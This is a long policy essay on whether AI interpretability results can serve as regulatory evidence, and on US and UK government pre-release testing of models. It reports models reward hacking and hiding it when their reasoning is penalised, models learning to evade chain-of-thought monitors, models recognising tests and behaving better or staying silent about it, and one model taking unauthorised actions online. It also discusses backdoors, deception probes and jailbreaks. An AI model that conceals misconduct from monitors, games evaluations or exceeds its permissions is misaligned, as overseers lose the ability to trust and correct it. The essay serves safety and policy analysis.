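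The grant conditions also affect who does the work and who can use it. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, though other foreign researchers can take part with approval. National laboratories can't participate. But DARPA expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so the EU's AI Office or Britain's AISI could use a good method without paying for it.

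Of the 13 government sponsors on the platform's list, 11 are military or intelligence bodies, and the other two are the NSF and CAISI (now CAISSI). CAISSI may have the clearest regulatory use for the results. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include assessing whether adversaries' AI systems contain backdoors. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger can easily miss the backdoor. Many Chinese models are free to download, so the centre can examine their internals without anyone's permission, but it lacks a dependable way to recognise a backdoor.

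DARPA is also trying to avoid the problem through its CLARA programme. The programme seeks to combine machine learning with automated reasoning because machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. If it works, the military would get systems that are easier to check from the start, but it would not help anyone understand the large language models companies already sell.

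Other public funders support interpretability more directly. In 2024 the NSF gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service that lets academics study the internals of large open models even if their universities can't afford to run them.

In Britain, AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public, private and charitable partners, including the Canadian government's AI safety institute. It listed interpretability among the fields it would support and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million and about 60 projects had been chosen. These totals cover many other subjects too, so the amount that went to interpretability researchers can't be worked out from them.

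### Whether to require interpretability

A government could instead require developers to use interpretability, or at least reward those that do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued against a requirement in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* because he thinks the technique is too undeveloped for legislators to know what to ask for. He still wants the research to move much faster, and hopes it will produce a tool that, like an MRI scan, lets developers look inside a model and diagnose its problems.

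Amodei would rather have governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which were more responsible. Anthropic would probably do well in that comparison because it has a large interpretability team, but the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on that. California has since adopted part of the idea in SB 53, but the safety frameworks published under that law don't have to cover interpretability.

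The Federation of American Scientists published *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a fellow in an AI safety policy programme. It notes that AI companies expect to need five to ten years to understand models' internals reliably, while some forecasters expected AI with general human-level abilities as early as 2027. If both are right, governments will have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and holding back while rivals go ahead.

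The memo recommends that the government fund basic interpretability research through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the results. It also recommends that agencies sign research agreements with companies and interpretability groups to look for security flaws in important AI systems and try to fix them. The hoped-for benefits include correcting outdated facts in a model, removing memorised secrets and blocking jailbreaks. Existing methods for editing a model's knowledge or making it forget can damage its other abilities, and the memo argues that a better understanding of the model's internals could reduce this damage.

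The third and most controversial recommendation is that agencies should prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work. They could do this by treating a lack of understanding as an added cost when they compare bids. Suppose one system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $11 million. If an agency adds $2 million to the first bid for the risk of failures that nobody could diagnose, the more interpretable system becomes the lower bid.

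The source of the $2 million is a difficulty. The memo acknowledges that agencies would need a ranking of systems by interpretability, which is currently hard to produce. It suggests that NIST could develop standard measures, but says even this may be premature. The procurement preference therefore depends on the research that the memo recommends the government fund first.

The same disagreement came up while experts were drafting the EU Code. One proposal would have committed signatories to research on the mechanisms inside their models. One reply was that the Code should set outcomes and leave the methods open, and that interpretability techniques weren't good enough to be compulsory.

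Supporters of a mandate can point out that laws sometimes push technology forward. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within a few years, before they had a practical way to do it, and by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. But inspectors could measure exhaust emissions, and nobody has a comparable measure of how well a developer understands its model. So a company could satisfy a mandate by producing plausible explanations, which is the danger DARPA warns about in automated interpretability.

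Amodei seems right about mandatory scans for now, but his argument is much weaker against other kinds of requirement. Legislators don't need a mature science to make companies disclose which interpretability tests they ran, what they found and whether the results affected a release. A company that ran no tests could say so. An agency buying AI for high-stakes work could also require access to the model's internals for its own experts. That would avoid the need for a ranking, though some companies would refuse to sell on those terms, and the agency would need experts who could use the access.

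## Whether interpretability results can serve as regulatory evidence

A company can already put interpretability results in its Model Report, and a regulator with white-box access could produce its own. How reliable the results must be depends on how the regulator uses them. An official can use a fairly unreliable method to decide which of a thousand transcripts to read first, but needs evidence that will hold up in court to fine a company, because the EU's Court of Justice can review any fine the Commission imposes under the AI Act.

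### What a regulator needs from a result

Strong evidence about a model's internals would have four properties:

- **A causal claim.** Something inside the model produces the behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.
- **A known error rate.** Researchers have tried the method on cases where they knew the right answer, and counted how often it missed a problem or reported one that wasn't there.
- **Reproducibility.** An independent team gets the same result, and reasonable changes to the method don't reverse it.
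- **Validity for the deployed model.** The finding holds for the version the public uses, with its system prompt, tools and latest training, and not just for a small research model or an earlier version.

Since the US Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, federal judges have considered whether anyone has tested an expert's method, how often it errs and whether other scientists accept it.

No current method has all four properties when researchers apply it to a leading commercial model.

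### Probes and false alarms

Probes come closest to having a known error rate, because researchers can run them on labelled examples and count the mistakes. They also use little enough compute to run on everything a model writes. *Monitoring concepts*, part of an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on monitors of this general kind.

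Suppose a probe catches 95% of a model's deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, roughly what Apollo Research reported for a deception probe on an open model in 2025. If one output in 10,000 is deceptive, a million outputs include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest outputs, so fewer than 1% of its 10,094 flags are correct.

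The probe is still useful for triage. At three minutes per output, a team would need 50,000 hours to read all million outputs but only about 500 to read the flagged ones, which include 95 of the 100 that matter.

The probe can also help with an investigation. After an incident, investigators might have 100 suspicious outputs, about half of them deceptive. The probe would flag 47 or 48 of the deceptive ones and probably no more than one of the honest ones, so about 99% of flags would be correct. Flags are more reliable here than before only because deception is much more common among the outputs being checked. However, the false-alarm rate may be higher in an investigation, since honest text about lying, such as a scene in a crime novel, could set off a deception probe. If the rate were 20%, about 83% of flags would be correct.

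A probe's flag can't prove that a company broke a rule. For 95% of the flags in ordinary use to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 200,000. To establish that rate by the 3/n rule, the company would have to run the probe on some 600,000 honest outputs without a false alarm.

The probe also can't reliably track how often a model deceives people. If the number of deceptive outputs doubled from 100 to 200, the number of flags would rise from 10,094 to 10,188. Chance alone typically shifts the total by about 100, so a regulator couldn't distinguish this increase from random variation.

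A second test with the same error rates would cut the 10,094 flagged outputs to about 90 deceptive ones and 100 honest ones, if its errors were independent of the first test's. But two probes fitted to similar examples would probably share many of their errors, so a different kind of test would be better, such as checking what the model said it did against the log of what it did.

These figures apply only if the probe performs as well in use as on the labelled examples. Researchers often produce those examples by telling a model to lie or play a role, and deception that arises on its own may look different inside the model. Researchers also can't count the real cases a probe has missed unless they find them some other way.

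*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers can mistake a probe's correlation for causation, and recommends following the probe with an experiment that changes the model's internal activity. This follow-up matters when a probe's result is offered as proof, but not when it is used only to decide what to investigate first.

### Features and circuits

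Researchers who want to make a causal claim usually look for features or circuits. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent a concept, and a circuit is a set of connected components that seems to carry out a task.

Researchers often find circuits by activation patching. They run the model on a normal prompt and on a version altered to weaken or remove the behaviour of interest. They then copy one component's activity from the normal run into the altered run and measure how much of the behaviour returns. The component's score is the result with the patch minus the result without it, and a high score suggests that the component contributes to the behaviour.

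Lan and colleagues use an imaginary medical study to show how this can go wrong. A model labels short patient descriptions as urgent if they include signs of a heart attack. The researchers in the study claim to have found the components responsible. Auditors obtain the exact model, code and data, check that the altered descriptions are realistic, and replicate the main experiments on new prompts. But the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors compare "urgent" with "not urgent" instead, several of the supposedly important components have almost no effect, or the opposite effect. The causal claim fails, and the auditors conclude that clinicians can't use the study yet.

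For example, on an altered description, the model might give "urgent" a probability of 10%, "not urgent" 30% and other answers 60%. With the patch, these might become 20%, 60% and 20%. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but only because the other answers became less likely, and the model still prefers "not urgent" by three to one.

The auditors in this story had reproduced the study's results before they found the error, so a regulator shouldn't treat reproducibility as enough.

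Real studies have also disagreed about much simpler systems. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of how a small network performs the same mathematical task. In 2025 a third paper found that both were partly right, but that their different methods had made them impossible to compare. If a fine had depended on which explanation was correct, each side could have called an expert with a peer-reviewed paper supporting its case.

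Lan and colleagues collect many other pitfalls, three of which would especially trouble a regulator. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks a network's activity into simpler parts, but retraining it from a different random start can produce different features. Automatic labelling can find sensible-looking features even in a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. And when researchers disable one pathway, another may take over its function, making the first look unimportant.

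Evidence about features and circuits is weakest for deployed models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) points out that much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks, and that many studies explain only the choice of a single next token. A regulator is more likely to ask why an agent deleted a database after working for six hours. Most methods also need access to a model's internals, which outsiders rarely get for commercial models.

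### Translating internal activity into text

A newer approach turns a model's activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version developed at Anthropic. It starts with two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes a pattern of activations in words, and the second tries to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. If the original activations contained a suspicion that the prompt was a test, a description that mentions the suspicion should make the rebuilt pattern more accurate.

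Officials could read the results without a machine learning background, and the method works on production models. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, although they became more informative as training went on in tests on three Claude models. A language model writes the descriptions and may add plausible details that weren't in the activity of the model being studied. Even a correct description shows only that the model being studied held some information, not that the information affected what it did.

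Outsiders can check part of this work because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models. Outsiders would need Anthropic's help to repeat the findings on Claude.

These tools are also changing quickly. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers by estimating how small changes there would affect later computation. It averages those estimates over many positions in many texts, weighting each position equally. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise. Their improved version sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readings. This is normal scientific progress, but it could be awkward for a regulator whose case relied on the older version.

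On 3 December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) set out Anthropic's view of how far to trust such tools. Translating activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now runs production monitors based on the tools. But Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems a sensible use of a method with no published error rate for real deception. It also gives the AI Office a useful benchmark, because a company that relies mainly on such a tool to justify accepting a risk trusts it more than its developers do.

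### Reading the chain of thought

A model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to obtain, and it can be very good. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes using one OpenAI model to check another's chain of thought for "reward hacking" during coding tasks. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Reading the chain of thought could be far more effective at catching this than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

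A model's written reasoning is good evidence only while the model writes down what it is doing, and training can change that by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google unintentionally penalised a model's written reasoning for taking shortcuts. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

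*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The model used fewer hacking-related words, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run after Google removed "thought visibility", the model's use of such words stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. This is only one run and one comparison, but the effect is large.

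If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Openly discussed hacks fell from about 89 to 80, while undisclosed hacks rose from 11 to 46. An official who counted only the openly discussed hacks would have seen a 10% drop, even though the total rose by 26%.

A rule that relies on reading a model's reasoning also has to cover how the company trained the model. In addition to the Code's points about training data and legibility, the AI Office could ask whether any reward or penalty depended on the reasoning, including by mistake, and how the company checked. A company that reports a drop in suspicious reasoning should have to show that suspicious behaviour dropped too.

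Regulators could also make the problem worse. If each worrying passage in a chain of thought led to a delayed launch or an information request, companies would have a reason to train models not to write them. Google cites its finding as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Rules should make that policy easy to keep, for instance by treating openly stated misconduct less harshly than concealment.

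Even a ban on penalising a model's reasoning might not be enough to keep that reasoning reliable as evidence. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments in toy environments, reports that penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its *output* also removed mentions of it from the reasoning. Every developer penalises some outputs, so no rule could eliminate this pressure. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a roundup of research from mid-2026, reports that training data describing chain-of-thought monitors can also lead models to evade them. A regulator that publishes exactly how it reads the reasoning may therefore weaken its own test.

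The latest models may need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model misbehaved than that it did not. If a model writes that it will disable a test and then disables it, investigators have a strong lead, which they can confirm in the log. They learn much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. By the end of Google's run, more than a third of the hacks would have passed a check for suspicious reasoning.

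### Why absence is so hard to show

Regulators would most like to know that a model has no hidden dangerous mechanism. Orgad and colleagues call verification a central challenge for regulation, and they say it is still a largely unsolved problem to make credible claims that a mechanism is absent, even for models whose parameters are public.

A researcher can show that a mechanism exists by finding it once, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every form it could take. The mechanism may be spread over many components or built from features that nobody has labelled. Networks can also contain backup pathways, so disabling the obvious one doesn't prove that the ability is gone. Several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well, as Lan and colleagues note, and the researcher may have found only the harmless explanation.

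A backdoor is even harder to detect, because it may leave no trace in the activations until the model receives the trigger. If none of 10,000 test prompts includes the trigger, clean probe readings on all of them provide almost no evidence of what would happen when somebody uses it. The 3/n rule doesn't help, since it applies only to situations like those tested.

A search that finds no backdoor can still lower the odds that a model has one. Suppose auditors think there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor. Their search method finds 80% of the backdoors that other researchers have deliberately planted in test models, and raises no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to about 1% (0.05 × 0.2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01). If the method would find only 20% of the backdoors a skilled attacker might create, the chance falls only to about 4%. The result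 therefore depends heavily on whether planted backdoors resemble real ones, and nobody has a good way to check that.

A complete explanation of the model would solve the problem, because it would include any dangerous mechanism. But the leading companies have become less ambitious about producing one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from fully reverse-engineering models by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic. His team used to aim mainly to break models into understandable parts and explain how they interact, but a full account has proved difficult, and the team now prefers safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months.

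Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers have misread the evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. The last layer of an older image model looked almost unreadable, which he blames on weak tools and ordinary design faults. In improved versions of the model, he finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, and he believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, a near-complete inspection of a model becomes much more plausible. But understanding what most neurons respond to doesn't reveal everything they can do together, so a regulator looking for a backdoor would still worry about what the inspection had missed.

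### What interpretability evidence has changed

Interpretability has already changed how one company reads its own safety tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recounts that the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action. When researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition and subtracted it during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

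This is fairly good evidence by the four standards above. Anthropic intervened on the model it was about to release, so the result was causal and relevant. It supports the suspicion, which Apollo Research had raised about its own tests, that the model behaved well partly because it was aware of being tested. But the 8% doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Subtracting the pattern only partly removed the awareness, so the true figure on those tests could be higher. The intervention could also have disturbed other parts of the model and moved the figure in either direction.

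The experiment showed that the 0% was meaningless as a measure of safety, but the release went ahead. The Code has no rule for what a company must do when its internal and behavioural evidence conflict. A signatory in this position should at least give the AI Office both numbers and widen its safety margin.

The method was also simple. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) stresses that this kind of direct intervention worked better than more complex techniques. That is encouraging for regulators, because a government tester with access to activations could learn this method much sooner than circuit mapping.

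Anthropic used text translations in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the translations revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. The auditors used the translations to decide where to look, then confirmed the findings with independent methods. Regulators should want this confirmation when a tool's error rate is unknown.

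Interpretability is also used to investigate incidents, including one in a government test. In August 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. AISI had given the model internet access, and the model was deliberately running without its usual safeguards. Lindsey says his team has since invested heavily in investigating that incident and others, because such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had improved its containment and monitoring by the end of August, while its in-depth analysis was still under way, so interpretability should not be credited with these first reforms.

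### Proposals for better evidence

Lan and colleagues want researchers to check each other's interpretability work continuously, instead of leaving it to a few peer reviewers before publication. They propose an online platform where people would post replications, failed experiments and criticism, much of which now gets lost in chat servers and social media. Researchers would debate guidelines there, with links to the experiments for and against each one, and professional auditors could adopt the well-supported ones. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn everyone relying on the claim if one of them proved false.

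They have also built a small prototype in which a language model checks an explanation of a circuit for seven kinds of evidence, such as tests on new data and comparisons with a meaningless baseline. The prototype passed a well-known type of circuit explanation on most points but found no evidence that the result held from different random starts. It does not check whether the evidence in the text is correct, so a company could learn to write reports that pass.

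One objection is that the field is too young for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that they want minimal rules that anyone can revise, and that nobody should rely on an auditing system until researchers have tested it in practice. General techniques such as activation patching should also outlast any particular tool. The lack of volunteers seems a bigger problem, because researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform doesn't yet have users. They also haven't worked out how to check claims about the largest models, where exhaustive testing would cost too much.

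Orgad and colleagues care more about whether people can act on an explanation than about whether it is correct. They call a result "actionable" if it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made, and they judge it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well researchers have tested that action. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues partly blame academic incentives, since a new method alone can get a paper accepted, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.

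In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to name the problem and the audience, propose an action, test it on realistic models and compare it with simpler methods such as prompting. The comparison is important because interpretability methods often perform worse. In one benchmark, prompting and further training often steered models better than they did. For policy, Orgad and colleagues would judge a method by whether it supports safety audits or makes monitoring cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment. Some researchers object that nobody can predict which curiosity-driven work will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't ask every project to be practical.

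A regulator needs findings that are both correct and actionable. The heart-attack study was highly actionable because it identified components for developers to modify, but its causal claim was wrong. Many findings about toy networks are correct but would give an official nothing to act on.

Neither proposal directly supplies the error rates that regulators lack. Researchers can get some from networks whose workings they already know, and Lan and colleagues point to a benchmark of 86 such networks, but these are far smaller than commercial models. A more relevant test would use copies of the commercial model. A company could train a hidden fault into some copies, then ask outside auditors to identify the faulty ones without knowing how many there were. If the auditors identified 18 of 20 faulty copies and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean ones, the AI Office would have a rough error rate for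 that method on that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have tried something similar with automated auditors, which did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had the text translations. Repeating the exercise with outside auditors on a leading model would take money and unusually deep access, but a regulator would learn more about the method from it than from another successful demonstration by the company that built it.

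## How government testing bodies examine models before release

Government testers often get a model before the public does, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. But CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain can't block a release. In June 2026, another part of the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both countries had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

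### One test, from agreement to decision

The review of Fable 5 required Anthropic's consent, because government testing in both countries depends on the developer's agreement. Like private evaluators, government testers need access to the model both with and without its safeguards.

Most public information about the Fable 5 tests concerns the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking them in the weeks before launch. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic expected narrower jailbreaks to exist. The number of hours is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks the testers tried and how often the narrow ones worked.

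Testers normally report flaws to the developer privately, so it can fix them before attackers learn about them. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's deployment. No law required such approval, and it's unclear who gave it or what protection Anthropic thought it had gained.

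The testers can't act on a test result, but other officials can. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports. Federal agencies can also use the results when they buy AI, since NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations for those purchases. In the EU, the AI Office can order corrective measures itself.

### What the published reports measured

CAISI published detailed results for three Chinese models between May and July 2026. All three are "open-weight" models, meaning that anyone could download their parameters or would soon be able to. These reports show much more about the testers' methods than anything published about Fable 5.

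CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks, and chose the set in advance so that it couldn't pick the tests on which the model did badly. Six of the nine show the pattern:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
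| PortBench (rewriting software in another language; private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model roughly matches Opus 4.6 on the first three and is far behind on the rest. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Some public questions may have been in the model's training data, and the easier tests may not separate good models from very good ones. CAISI's results don't show which explanation matters more.

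CAISI combines the benchmarks using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the values that best fit all the results and puts them on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

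CAISI gives each of five subjects equal weight in the total score. It used only one benchmark to measure DeepSeek's hacking ability and estimated that score from only some of the benchmark's tasks, so a different hacking test could have changed the total noticeably.

CAISI next tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published 22 days after the release, put the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability closer to that of Opus 4.6, from February. The private evaluator Irregular, in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also placed it in the range of those two models but found it less reliable. In UK AISI's own tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed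 models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

Three groups reached similar answers about GLM-5.2, which is better evidence than any one report. The results also give governments a rough idea of how much time they have after a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability, since anyone may be able to download a model with similar ability about half a year later.

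### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the parameters were due.

One of the testers' two main exercises was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and gets credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

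The other exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished it in six and seven.

AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 is well behind the leading models but can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Both conclusions seem right, with some caveats. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. The practice network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. The testers could also run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot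 hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show what an ordinary customer could get from each model.

Neither government had any authority over Moonshot. The report could usefully warn companies to strengthen their defences before the parameters came out, but four days is very little time to do that.

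### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April had raised fears about AI hacking. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

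Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. Because the partners get the model before the public does, the public could wait longer than 30 days.

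The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that refuses to participate therefore does not violate the order.

CAISI plays a small role in these arrangements. The order doesn't name it, and mentions its parent agency, NIST, only as a body to consult. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. But CAISI published the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results in July, so the pause may have been short or may have covered only American models.

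### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a filing in a later lawsuit.

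The letter restricted access only for foreign nationals, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Accounts of the scope can therefore accurately describe either a limit on foreign access or a worldwide shutdown, depending on whether they refer to the order or its effect.

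The disagreement about the reason is harder to resolve. The day before the letter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary to warn that users could jailbreak the models, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to fix the problem.

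Anthropic also disputed that the problem was serious. It said the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with Amazon's research report. Anthropic had shared the report with her.

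Administration officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had given a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos, and said they had threatened export controls over it some weeks earlier. The source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing to be threatened.

Anthropic and the government agree that someone found a way around a safeguard, but disagree about how much harm it could do. The public evidence about the harm favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company itself. Officials may have had classified evidence that they couldn't share. But they had apparently set no limit in advance on how easily a model could be jailbroken, so nobody could say whether Fable 5 had exceeded it. In the earlier example, the imaginary developer Heron knew before testing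 that its safeguards must fail no more than 10% of the time under attack. Amazon's finding could have led to a quick decision if Anthropic and the government had agreed on a similar limit.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department's legal argument was also new. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department's letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. US export law can treat "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. It's doubtful that answering a prompt releases Anthropic's technology, since the user never sees the parameters or the source code.

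The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The essay compares this with software. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority for the controls was plausible but the facts were unclear. The company Legion LegalTech sued over the controls on 23 June.

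The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. According to DW, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had accepted conditions, including proactive work on security. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and CAISI researchers tested the filter. Their test may have helped to bring the model back, although nobody has shown that a CAISI test contributed to its removal.

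### GPT-5.6 and the licensing debate

OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the company said it didn't think this should become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

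In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner argues that the US now has a licensing system in practice, though no single step created it. He says the government now influences when a leading model comes out and who gets it first, and companies have seen the action taken against Anthropic. He thinks that action may have been legitimate, but he doesn't trust a president to use such a power without oversight from Congress and the courts.

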